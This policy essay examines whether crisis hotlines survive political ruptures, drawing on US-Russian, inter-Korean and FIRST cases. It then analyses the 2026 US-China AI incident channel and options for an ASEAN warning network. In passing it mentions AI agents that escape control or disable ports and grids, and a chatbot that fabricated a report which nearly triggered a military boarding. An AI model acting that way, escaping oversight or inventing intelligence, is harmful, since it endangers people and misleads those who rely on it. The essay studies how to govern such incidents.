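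One of the channels from 2013, the cyber link between the nuclear centres, outlasted the first freeze. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The link didn't have to be reopened, because officers at both ends were still on duty for other purposes. However, the message was political and came from the White House.

#### The suspensions at FIRST

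Political conflict has affected FIRST, on which Tang wants to build, even though it is a membership body and not a government agency. In September 2019 it suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, whose response team was a member. Fierce Network's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that FIRST said it had acted on legal advice after a change in American export rules. The US Commerce Department had restricted trade with Huawei in May, though a temporary licence allowed some dealings to continue. FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, evidently judged the licence too narrow to cover its dealings with Huawei. Its director said that responders everywhere should work to limit the effect of sanctions on their community.

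When Huawei was suspended from FIRST, it lost access to the network's specialist discussion groups and its automated platform for sharing information on malicious software. TechNode (2019) pointed out that this could put Huawei's many users at risk. TechNode also names Alibaba among the members, so the suspension did not cut off China as a whole. But it shows that a change in one country's trade law can remove a member from a network even when the members want to keep cooperating.

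The break with Russia was wider. On 1 March 2022 CENTR, the European association of internet domain registries, suspended its Russian member, saying it had to "safeguard trust within the CENTR community" (CENTR, 2022). An emergency meeting that month led to the suspension of the Russian and Belarusian teams from Trusted Introducer, a European directory that vouches for response teams, according to notes by GÉANT, which connects Europe's research networks. FIRST also suspended a team at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The team replied in *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022) that the decision called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet that opposes the suspensions, says that FIRST excluded both Russian and Belarusian teams, including one at Russia's central bank.

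Kaspersky's statement gives no reason for FIRST's decision, so it is unclear whether sanctions law forced it, as it did in Huawei's case. CENTR's reason is clearer and counts more against Tang's claim. Its board suspended the Russian registry because of what the Russian government had done, and described this as protecting trust. The board had not found that the registry had become less competent or had leaked anything. Ukraine's registry was also a member, and its staff could hardly be expected to share information comfortably with colleagues in Moscow that week. Technical trust depends partly on politics, because a specialist who trusts a colleague personally may still wonder who else reads that colleague's messages.

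#### WannaCry

The best-known counterexample is the response to the 2017 WannaCry attack, which Chatham House cites as showing that experts can work outside normal diplomacy. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, which gave experts a strong reason to talk across borders.

The case study by Wilkinson and colleagues, however, is mostly about Britain. Private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response, sharing information quickly and informally. Even so, some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice reached them too late. None of this required rival governments to talk to each other. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that the attack produced "minimal international governance", since no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. WannaCry is good evidence that experts can act before ministers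 have understood the problem. But no government had forbidden the contacts described in the case study, so WannaCry doesn't show whether such contacts would survive a ban.

Individual engineers can text each other after a ban, and some probably do. But a hotline can't depend on such messages, because the senders risk their jobs and perhaps prosecution, and the recipients can't tell whether the sender speaks for anyone else. Governments can instead authorise contact in advance. An officer at the American nuclear centre can forward a launch notice without a minister's approval because a 1988 agreement already permits it. A leader who wanted to stop the notices would have to order it and answer for the decision, whereas if every call needed authorisation, a nervous official could block one by doing nothing.

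### What separates the lines that survived

The table sets out twelve channels. "Routine" means that the two sides use the channel regularly even when nothing is wrong.

| Channel | Host | Use | Duty to send messages | Under political strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India-Pakistan lists of nuclear sites | Foreign ministries | Routine | Yes | Kept going |
| India-Pakistan line between military directors | Military | Routine | No | Kept going |
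| US-Russian launch notices | Diplomats and military | Routine | Yes | Kept going, at least until late 2024 |
| North Korea and UN Command | Military | Routine | No | Kept going in recent years; silent from 2013 to 2018 |
| US-Russian notices under New START | Diplomats and military | Routine | Yes | Stopped in 2023 |
| US-China maritime safety talks | Military | Routine | Meetings only | Stopped for 20 months |
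| Inter-Korean lines | Civilian and military | Routine | No | Stopped repeatedly |
| FIRST's exchanges with Huawei and Russian teams | Civilian | Routine | No | Stopped by suspension |
| US-Russian cyber channels | Mostly civilian | Occasional | No | Stopped in 2014 and 2022 |
| US-China leaders' hotline | Leaders' offices | Crisis | No | Unanswered in 1999 and 2001 |
| US-China defence line | Military | Crisis | No | Unusable in 2022, declined in 2023 |
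| Japan-China defence line | Military | Crisis | No | Apparently not working in 2025 |

A civilian host does not seem to help a crisis line much during political conflict. Three of the four channels that kept working had soldiers at one or both ends, and the civilian networks of 2022 broke down within weeks.

Routine use looks more promising, because all four survivors are routine and every line kept for crises failed. However, four routine channels also failed. If routine use made no difference at all, the chance that the four survivors would all happen to fall among the eight routine channels would be

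(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 14%.

A 14% chance is too high to rule out luck. Routine use is also only one of six features one might check, along with the host, the breadth of the subject, mutual benefit, the legal basis and exposure to sanctions. If each feature independently had a 14% chance of matching the outcomes this closely by accident, the chance that at least one would is about 60%. The twelve cases are also not a random sample, since commentators remember dramatic failures and seldom write about calls that were answered. Several cases could be classified either way. The US-China defence line, for example, failed in 2022 but had worked in 2020.

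Comparing pairs of channels between the same rivals is more informative than looking at the totals. The launch notices and the New START notices between the United States and Russia had the same hosts, the same equipment and a similar legal basis, and both were narrow and routine. The main difference was what each side would lose by stopping. Without launch notices, either country might mistake a test for an attack within minutes. Losing the treaty's notices would leave each knowing less about the other's forces, but that was less urgent, and both still had satellites. Similarly, North Korea gained something by ignoring the South's calls, but cutting off its phone link with American troops could lead to a misunderstanding that got its own soldiers killed.

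So mutual benefit seems to matter most, and it has to be immediate. The weakness of this explanation is that one can always say after the fact that a surviving line must have been useful. The maritime safety talks give reason for caution, because they too protected both sides' crews and China suspended them anyway. Perhaps Beijing withheld them because it thought Washington was more worried about a collision.

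The legal basis gives only partial protection, as New START shows. Its weak point is predictable, because a treaty's notifications end when the treaty expires. Sanctions law is the only listed factor that designers can deal with almost completely in advance. Governments that want a hotline to survive the next round of sanctions could write an exemption for incident notifications into their export rules. The exemption should be clear enough that a cautious lawyer at a network like FIRST would rely on it.

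The AI hotline messages most likely to survive a rupture are narrow ones that protect both sides within hours, such as the addresses an agent is attacking from. Joint research, exchanges of test results and training visits would probably end first. That is a problem for Tang's plan, which relies on those activities to build trust. The network would probably have to rely for a year or two on trust built before the rupture, and its duty officers will change in that time.

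### Do hotlines prevent escalation?

There seems to be little or no quantitative research on whether hotlines between states reduce escalation. Ruhl says such research is difficult because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can rerun history without the hotline. Governments also install hotlines where they fear war, so comparing the number of crises in countries with and without them would misleadingly make hotlines look dangerous.

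There have also been too few crises to measure reliably whether hotlines prevent war. Suppose that 10% of crises escalate to war without a hotline and 5% with one, which would be a very large effect. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 430 crises with a hotline and 430 without. Lists of international crises since the First World War contain roughly 500, and most involved no hotline.

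Historians can still examine individual calls. Ruhl's best example is from 2020, when American officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise US attack before the presidential election. Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time," he allegedly said. No war followed, though there probably wouldn't have been one without the call either. The case shows that a line can work when relations are bad if both commanders want to talk.

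In a 2010 review of laboratory experiments in which people could either cooperate or exploit one another, the psychologist Daniel Balliet found that letting them communicate raised cooperation substantially, and that talking face to face helped more than writing. A 1962 study by Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss is less encouraging. Pairs of players ran rival trucking companies that shared a one-lane road, and some players had gates with which to block the other. The players could also talk over an intercom. When both had gates, they made little use of the intercom, and being able to talk did not noticeably help them. The players were volunteers with a few imaginary dollars at stake, so neither result transfers directly to governments. But the second result, that people who can hurt each other may not talk even when they have the means, looks a good deal like Beijing and Washington in 2001.

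### Silence as a message

A government may deliberately leave a crisis call unanswered, in which case better equipment would not help. Silence can express anger, give leaders time to work out what happened, or put pressure on a rival who is anxious to talk. It can also be a bargaining chip. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part in an AI channel, as it has for earlier ones.

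The objection is right about leaders' lines. It is weaker for a technical hotline, provided that governments have another way to show displeasure. They can cancel a summit, recall an ambassador or suspend the annual meeting while the duty officers keep acknowledging messages. In North Korea's case, the phone kept working despite the anger. Karson and Koh respond to the bargaining problem by arguing that both governments should see roughly equal risk, so that neither can use the channel as leverage without endangering itself. A stolen model that threatens everyone's banks meets this earlier condition of mutual benefit better than an accident that hurts only one side.

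Reliability also makes silence more suspicious. Suppose country B thinks A is equally likely to be innocent or behind an attack, and then A does not answer its call. A guilty A would stay silent 90% of the time. If an innocent A would also ignore 60% of calls because it is offended, silence raises B's suspicion only from 50% to 60% (0.9 / 1.5). If an innocent A would miss just 5% of calls, silence raises it to 95% (0.9 / 0.95). An innocent government with a record of answering therefore has a strong reason to keep answering. But a cut cable would also look like guilt, so a dependable line has a greater need for a backup than an unreliable one.

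### Deception

A rival can also answer promptly and lie, as the Soviet Union did through a channel that relied on personal trust. In 1961 and 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, met Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, dozens of times and carried messages between the two countries' leaders. In the autumn of 1962 he passed on an assurance that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, when it was sending nuclear missiles. Bolshakov apparently did not know this, so Kennedy's trust in him may have been justified, even though it did Kennedy harm.

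Joint tests and years of friendly contact offer no protection against a government that uses the hotline to deceive the other side. If a ministry gives an honest evaluator a false statement, the evaluator will pass it on in good faith. The evaluator's reputation abroad for honesty could be quite useful to that government.

Still, lies are easier to catch on a technical line than on a diplomatic one. An engineer can search a log for an address within minutes, whereas Kennedy could not inspect the ships' cargo. A government that sends false addresses will soon lose the line and the warnings it would have received. The threat of that loss deters small lies better than large ones, because a state that is about to start a war will give up a hotline for one day of confusion. Officers should therefore never rely on the line for assurances about intentions.

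### False comfort

The last objection is that a hotline may make governments careless. American officials have reported that their Chinese counterparts compare crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver. The argument is that the American navy will sail closer if both navies know they can always phone each other. Similarly, AI developers might test dangerous agents on the open internet because they expect someone to call if anything goes wrong.

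How serious this is depends on the size of two effects. If a line prevents a share h of incidents from escalating, and the extra confidence raises the number of incidents by a share k, the line does good on balance as long as

(1 + k) × (1 − h) < 1.

A line that prevents 20% of escalations remains worthwhile unless incidents rise by more than 25%. If it prevents only 2%, a rise of just over 2% would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest against the least effective lines, which governments may announce at a summit and then hardly use.

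Japan's experience fits this. Its defence ministry has disclosed only the first call on the hotline with China, so members of the ruling party could not tell whether the line worked until they needed it. Only three of the annual meetings under the same arrangement had taken place by December 2025. "Without good relations in times of normalcy, misunderstanding is more likely to occur," a senior Japanese officer told Jiji Press. Publishing how often test calls succeed would let parliaments judge how far to rely on a line, without revealing what anyone said on it. Governments should also practise for unanswered calls, so that Country B's engineers know how to protect their substations if Country A does not respond all night.

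## The channel agreed by the United States and China in 2026

Although Beijing had left American crisis calls unanswered in 1999, 2001 and 2023, the United States and China announced a new channel for AI incidents on 25 and 26 September 2026. It seems to be the first of its kind between rival powers, so it is relevant to Tang's claim that a technical line can work without political alignment. Ten weeks after the announcement, neither government had publicly named the people who would answer it.

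### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The two countries had tried to talk about AI before. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI after they met in San Francisco in 2023, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials don't seem to have held a second round of the Geneva talks.

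Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). AI was probably a side issue for Xi. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and hold off new American tariffs and export controls. Specialists writing in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project, were unsure how promising the new channels were.

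Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, had worried specialists in both countries, which gave the two governments a technical reason to talk as well. A government may fear that a rival will use such a model against it or lose control of the model. Officials in Washington and Beijing probably feared both, but a hotline can help only with loss of control.

In July, former American officials offered another argument for safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who will reveal very little.

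Relations over AI were tense in the weeks before the deal. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, warned around the same time that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade with the United States, for eight hours at a New York bank's headquarters. Bessent then announced that the two sides had agreed to open a formal channel for talks. It would include an emergency line and aim for a shared view of the main dangers, such as agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

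In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan suggests that a CNN report of 18 September may explain the timing of the talks, which began in New York two days later. CNN described a near miss that spring, during the American conflict with Iran. An analyst at the US special operations command had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

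Neither government has connected the two events, though the dates fit. The leaders had agreed on an AI dialogue four months before the story came out. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television that in May the two sides had also agreed in principle on the incident channel. The near miss may still have mattered to the Americans, who knew about it long before CNN did.

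China was slow to confirm any of this. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China had agreed to the line. Guo referred the reporter to what China had already published about the trade talks, and to the "competent authorities" for anything more specific (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026). The same day, the commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" in New York, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports nothing from the ministry about a line.

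Guo may have been hiding a disagreement, but more likely Beijing wanted to leave the announcement to Xi, who was in Washington that day for a state visit. China confirmed the channel in writing two days later, and by 28 September it was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

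### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published its statement late on 25 September, hours after Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. China published its own the next day. The table compares the two statements' passages on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American passage, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints the Chinese one in full.

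| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Already "established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two governments also differ on what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to call it "super intelligence" instead. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese government didn't use it in its statement.

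The difference in wording is harmless for now because both governments mean the same technology. But in older usage, "superintelligence" means a machine far more capable than any human. An American lawyer who took the word in that sense could conclude that the channel does not cover an ordinary coding agent that has shut down a port. A Chinese official could read "AI incidents" so broadly that the term would include a chatbot's remark about Taiwan. American and Russian negotiators dealt with a similar problem in 2013 by combining half of each side's preferred phrase in one sentence. A short list of examples in both languages would work better here, because a duty officer could use it without knowing which term each president prefers.

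Both governments also used the term "communication channel", although Bessent had spoken of a hotline or an "incident line" on American television, according to Phoenix's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). A channel could be a staffed duty desk, two officials with each other's mobile numbers, or an email address. Australia's experience with OpenAI's email shows that the choice matters a great deal.

### What was still open in November

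Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, at a gala dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

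A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no official had publicly explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what either side would have to do after one. Wang regards that threshold as the real dispute and expects Beijing to insist on equal treatment so that Washington doesn't define it for both countries.

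Rudd was more optimistic, saying on the Chinese programme, broadcast by early October, that as far as he knew the channel was already running. His account is second-hand, and five weeks later Bessent still described the channel as something to establish. Perhaps Rudd had heard that a few officials had exchanged phone numbers.

As Bessent described the channel, each side would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This is sensible, but it leaves a gap for models that no one controls any longer. If criminals in a third country run a Chinese model that anyone can download, Beijing may reasonably think it has nothing to report, and Washington may still hold Beijing responsible.

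Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It reports no decision about the dialogue or the channel. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have some guardrails, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), which cites Reuters. On the same day he promised to oppose strong regulation of AI.

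As of early December, there seems to be no public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent was due to accompany Trump, or both governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. The new Board of Trade, which also came out of the year's summits, first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). So if the AI dialogue had met and settled something, one of the two governments would probably have mentioned it. The leaders' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

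The first hotline was set up faster than the 2026 channel. Washington and Moscow signed their agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line 71 days later. The White House's statement was 71 days old on 5 December 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because the negotiators of 1963 had settled the equipment and the cable route in an annex before they signed, while the leaders in 2026 announced the channel first and left those details to their officials. Agreeing on what to send is now harder than installing the equipment, since two governments could connect a pair of secure terminals within days.

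### Why the trade negotiators have it

The US Treasury secretary, the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier for the economy led the September AI talks, which were part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This is a strange arrangement for a technical hotline. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese port at ten on a Tuesday morning in December, it would be nine on Monday evening in Washington. A Treasury official who took the call would first have to find an evaluator in another department.

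The arrangement has one large advantage, which is that trade negotiators meet often, have deadlines and can reach their presidents. An AI dialogue that shares a delegation with the tariff talks will at least be scheduled. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no such process behind them and apparently lapsed after one round.

But trade talks also break down. The current truce runs only until 10 January 2027, although BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the trade talks have a 20% chance of collapsing within a year and taking the channel with them, and that the channel has a separate 10% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Its chance of surviving the year is then

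0.8 × 0.9 = 72%,

compared with 90% if it had a home of its own. However well the officials ran the channel, they could not get the first figure above 80%.

Greer has said that controls on the export of AI chips to China are not on the agenda of the talks, according to Wang. Leaving out the most bitter dispute protects the dialogue for a while, but either side could still link chip controls to the dialogue later. Negotiators who routinely trade concessions, such as tariffs for soybeans, will quickly see that an AI channel might give them leverage. The best course may be to let the trade mechanism launch the channel and then move the duty desks elsewhere.

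### The IAPS design

In a proposal for IAPS that came out before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh proposed that the State Department host the channel in Washington, with help from CAISI, the centre that tests advanced models. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would host it with the Cyberspace Administration, which already coordinates the response to cyber incidents. Their other principles include civilian control, roughly equal risk for both sides, tiers of urgency, and a narrow scope that excludes attacks clearly attributable to a state.

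Guo's answer in September suggests that China's foreign ministry did not regard the line as its business, so Beijing may prefer another host.

The pairing also adds handovers. A warning from an American developer would go to CAISI, the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and finally the port, a total of five handovers. If each of ten facts has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, as in the earlier example, the chance that all ten arrive intact is about 8%. If CAISI could write directly to the Cyberspace Administration and copy in the diplomats, there would be three handovers and the chance would be 21%. Both chances are low, which is a reason to attach the developer's original text to every message, so that diplomats do not have to retype details such as firmware numbers.

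A channel of this kind also needs someone to maintain it between incidents. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four functions:

- The two sides develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
- They routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and their own domestic rules.
- They agree on procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
- They consult after an incident and review what happened.

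The first and third functions would provide most of what is missing from the September statements. The second would give the duty officers something to send in quiet months. The fourth is the hardest for rival governments, because a review may show that one knew more than it told the other.

A coordinating group would run the dialogue. Its subgroups for military and civilian matters would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The subgroups would address a mismatch MacCarthy and Schonander noticed in Geneva, where American engineers sat opposite Chinese diplomats. Including industry is more doubtful. Companies have the records that everyone else needs, but an American developer that believes Chinese rivals have copied its models will be reluctant to describe its failures in front of them. Developers could instead report to their own government, which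 would pass on only what the other side needs for its defence.

Godek and Elmgren use the maritime talks that the two militaries have held since 1998 as their model. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The maritime talks met all three conditions and China still suspended them in 2022, so the conditions may be necessary but are not sufficient. The precedent is more encouraging about recovery, because the navies could return to an existing agreement when the presidents decided to restore military contacts.

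The two governments could start with something smaller. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the two capitals "need a habit of talking", and a habit does not require a shared taxonomy. Each government could name one civilian office, give the other its number and send a weekly test message, which would not depend on the thresholds still under negotiation. After six months the two offices would have exchanged about 50 messages, and each would know whether the other answers on weekends. This would not be an incident channel, but it would be more than was on the public record at the start of December.

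### The separate military memorandum

According to the Chinese statement of 26 September, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This second promise got less attention. The passage gives no date for the memorandum and does not mention AI.

For some AI incidents, this memorandum may matter more than the AI channel. In the cargo ship case, a chatbot's error nearly sent American troops onto a Chinese vessel, and the people who needed to talk were officers with the power to stop the boarding. A civilian evaluator at CAISI would not have known that the operation was under way, and the American side would not have wanted to explain to a Chinese internet regulator how its special forces use chatbots.

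The benefit of a military call is less clear. If American officers had asked Beijing about the cargo and heard that it was harmless, they would hardly have believed it, because Beijing would have said the same if the ship had been smuggling. The operation stopped because an American analyst read an American report. A call would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead, because quickly admitting that the intelligence was wrong might have kept Chinese warships away. The officer making the call would have had to admit the mistake within minutes, whereas India took two days to acknowledge its stray missile in 2022.

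The negotiators could still easily add AI to the memorandum. One clause might require each side to tell the other when an uncrewed craft has lost contact with its operators. Another might let either duty room forward a message to the civilian channel. The adapted defence line that Godek and Elmgren want would go further, but only if China answered it.

### Permission came first

The agreement is strong evidence for the mildest version of Tang's claim. The two governments are competing in AI and cannot agree on a name for the channel, but they have agreed in principle to warn each other when AI goes wrong. They did so less than three weeks after one accused the other's companies of copying its models, and neither had to change its policy on chips, censorship or regulation.

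It gives us much less evidence about whether the channel would survive bad relations, because the two countries made the deal during a thaw. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, extended their trade truce and praised each other at length. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, but Xi still received Trump warmly. That shows the relationship could withstand a dispute about AI at a time when both leaders wanted it to, whereas China's refusals to answer came when relations were much worse.

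Analysts disagree about how much relations have improved. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working groups and military contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Trump and Bessent have described the relationship in more personal terms. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, Ng reports. Bessent said in New York that the relationship between the two presidents now defines relations between the countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If they are right, the channel would last only until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

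Tang expected technical trust to sustain a network where politics could not. The 2026 channel does not support the strongest version of this claim, in which specialists keep a line going without political permission. The politicians agreed first, and the specialists, if they have met at all, have yet to build any trust. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that Trump himself had directed the dialogue. The public accounts of the negotiations name presidents, a vice premier, a Treasury secretary and a trade representative, but no one who evaluates AI models.

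The next test of the channel may well be a dispute over Taiwan. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, and a visit to the island led Beijing to cancel the maritime talks in 2022. The two governments could prepare by agreeing in writing that alerts about AI incidents will continue even if either side suspends every other meeting. Beijing may refuse, because it would be giving up a way of showing displeasure. Even a refusal would be useful, because it would warn Washington that Beijing might suspend the alerts before anyone there had come to rely on them.

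## How a regional network in Asia could be built

Even if the channel between Washington and Beijing works perfectly, it will reach only two governments. A power company in Vietnam or a bank in Malaysia would need another route, and Tang wanted Asia to build one from organisations it already has. ASEAN is the obvious one to start with. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) lists eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Timor-Leste.

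### Three ways to connect eleven countries

If every pair of members keeps its own line, a network of n countries needs n(n − 1)/2 lines, so ASEAN would need

11 × 10 / 2 = 55.

A regional network of 11 members would need only 11 links if each member connected to a central desk. A shared directory would also have 11 entries, but any member could use it to call any other directly.

| Layout | What members maintain | How a warning travels | If something fails |
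|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | 55 lines, each with its own agreement | Directly | One pair loses contact |
| Central desk | 11 links and a staffed office | Through the desk | Everyone loses contact if the desk is down |
| Shared directory | 11 entries and common rules | Directly | Members use their last copy |

Each country can use one phone and one signing key for all its lines, so the 55 lines would not need separate equipment. The main burden would be negotiation, because each of the 55 pairs of countries would have to agree on definitions, confidentiality and operating hours.

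A central desk would save the sender time. Suppose Vietnam sends a signed warning to the other ten members, and each of them phones back to confirm it. At three minutes a call, Vietnam's duty officer spends half an hour on the phone while an AI agent is out of control in the country's power grid. With a desk, the officer takes one call, and the desk's staff confirm to the other members that the warning is genuine. But the staff might take 20 minutes to read and forward the warning, and they may introduce mistakes. On the earlier estimate, staffing the desk at all hours would cost about $1.1 million a year, or $100,000 per member, on top of each member's own on-call roster.

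If the desk is out of action for 1% of the year, the whole region goes without warnings for about 88 hours. If members can also call each other directly, and those calls fail 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both routes will be down together for about four hours a year.

Political pressure threatens the desk more than a power cut does. Many of the online scams that hit Southeast Asians come from compounds in other ASEAN countries, whose governments may not want that stated in a warning. ASEAN decides by consensus, and if the desk needed every member's consent to forward a message, the embarrassed government could veto it. The host country's government could also pressure the staff.

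The best layout is therefore probably a shared directory that members use to call each other directly, plus an existing office that can relay messages for members who want help with checking or translation. The office should have no power to hold a message back.

### Who could run it

| Candidate | Mandate | Members | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| APCERT | Computer security incidents | Response teams from across the Asia-Pacific | Japan's coordination centre provides the secretariat; no published budget found |
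| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Skills, research and good practice in AI safety | ASEAN governments | Secretariat planned in Kuala Lumpur; no published funding model found |
| ASEAN Regional CERT | Information sharing and communication in a cyber crisis | National CERTs of ASEAN members | A facility in Singapore, which funds it |
| A new body | Whatever its founders agree | Whoever joins | None yet |

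The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE, has the most suitable name, but its listed functions do not include responding to incidents. ASEAN's leaders announced the network in a declaration at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, it will be voluntary and non-binding. Its functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* describes the remit as capacity building, regulatory preparedness and "safeguard measures". A hotline could count as a safeguard measure if the term were read broadly, but no government seems to have suggested this publicly.

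The network also seems to have done very little in 2026. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In January 2026, the members' digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, 2026, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*). By July the date had slipped, and the secretary-general said the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). As of early December, there seems to be no public announcement that this has happened.

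A year's delay is not unusual for an organisation of eleven governments, but a network without a working secretariat could not run a hotline in 2027. It could later supply evaluators. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* mentions planned partnerships with universities and industry, whose staff a CERT could call when the CERT does not understand what a model is doing.

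The ASEAN Regional CERT is much closer to what a hotline needs. It opened its physical facility in October 2024, and ASEAN (2026), in its cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030, wants it to become the region's hub for crises and information exchange. According to the strategy, ASEAN still has to strengthen real-time sharing during a crisis, and differences in definitions and procedures can slow its members down. The strategy suggests, only as "potential initiatives", a feasibility study on regional crisis response, a template for reporting incidents, and channels through which one state could notify another or ask for help. It discusses AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders, so the Regional CERT would need a wider mandate before it took calls about a model that misbehaves without any attacker.

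APCERT has more experience. Teams from Australia, China, Japan and South Korea founded it in February 2003, according to TWCERT/CC (2020). Its members already run drills together and vet newcomers. However, its member teams have other jobs, and it cannot order any government to reply.

Governments could also create a new body. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested at the United Nations that managing AI risks might require a new international institution (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)). The founders could give a new body the right mandate from the start, but setting it up would be slow. ASEAN's members signed their agreement on disaster management in 2005, but the AHA Centre, which coordinates disaster relief under it, did not open until 2011.

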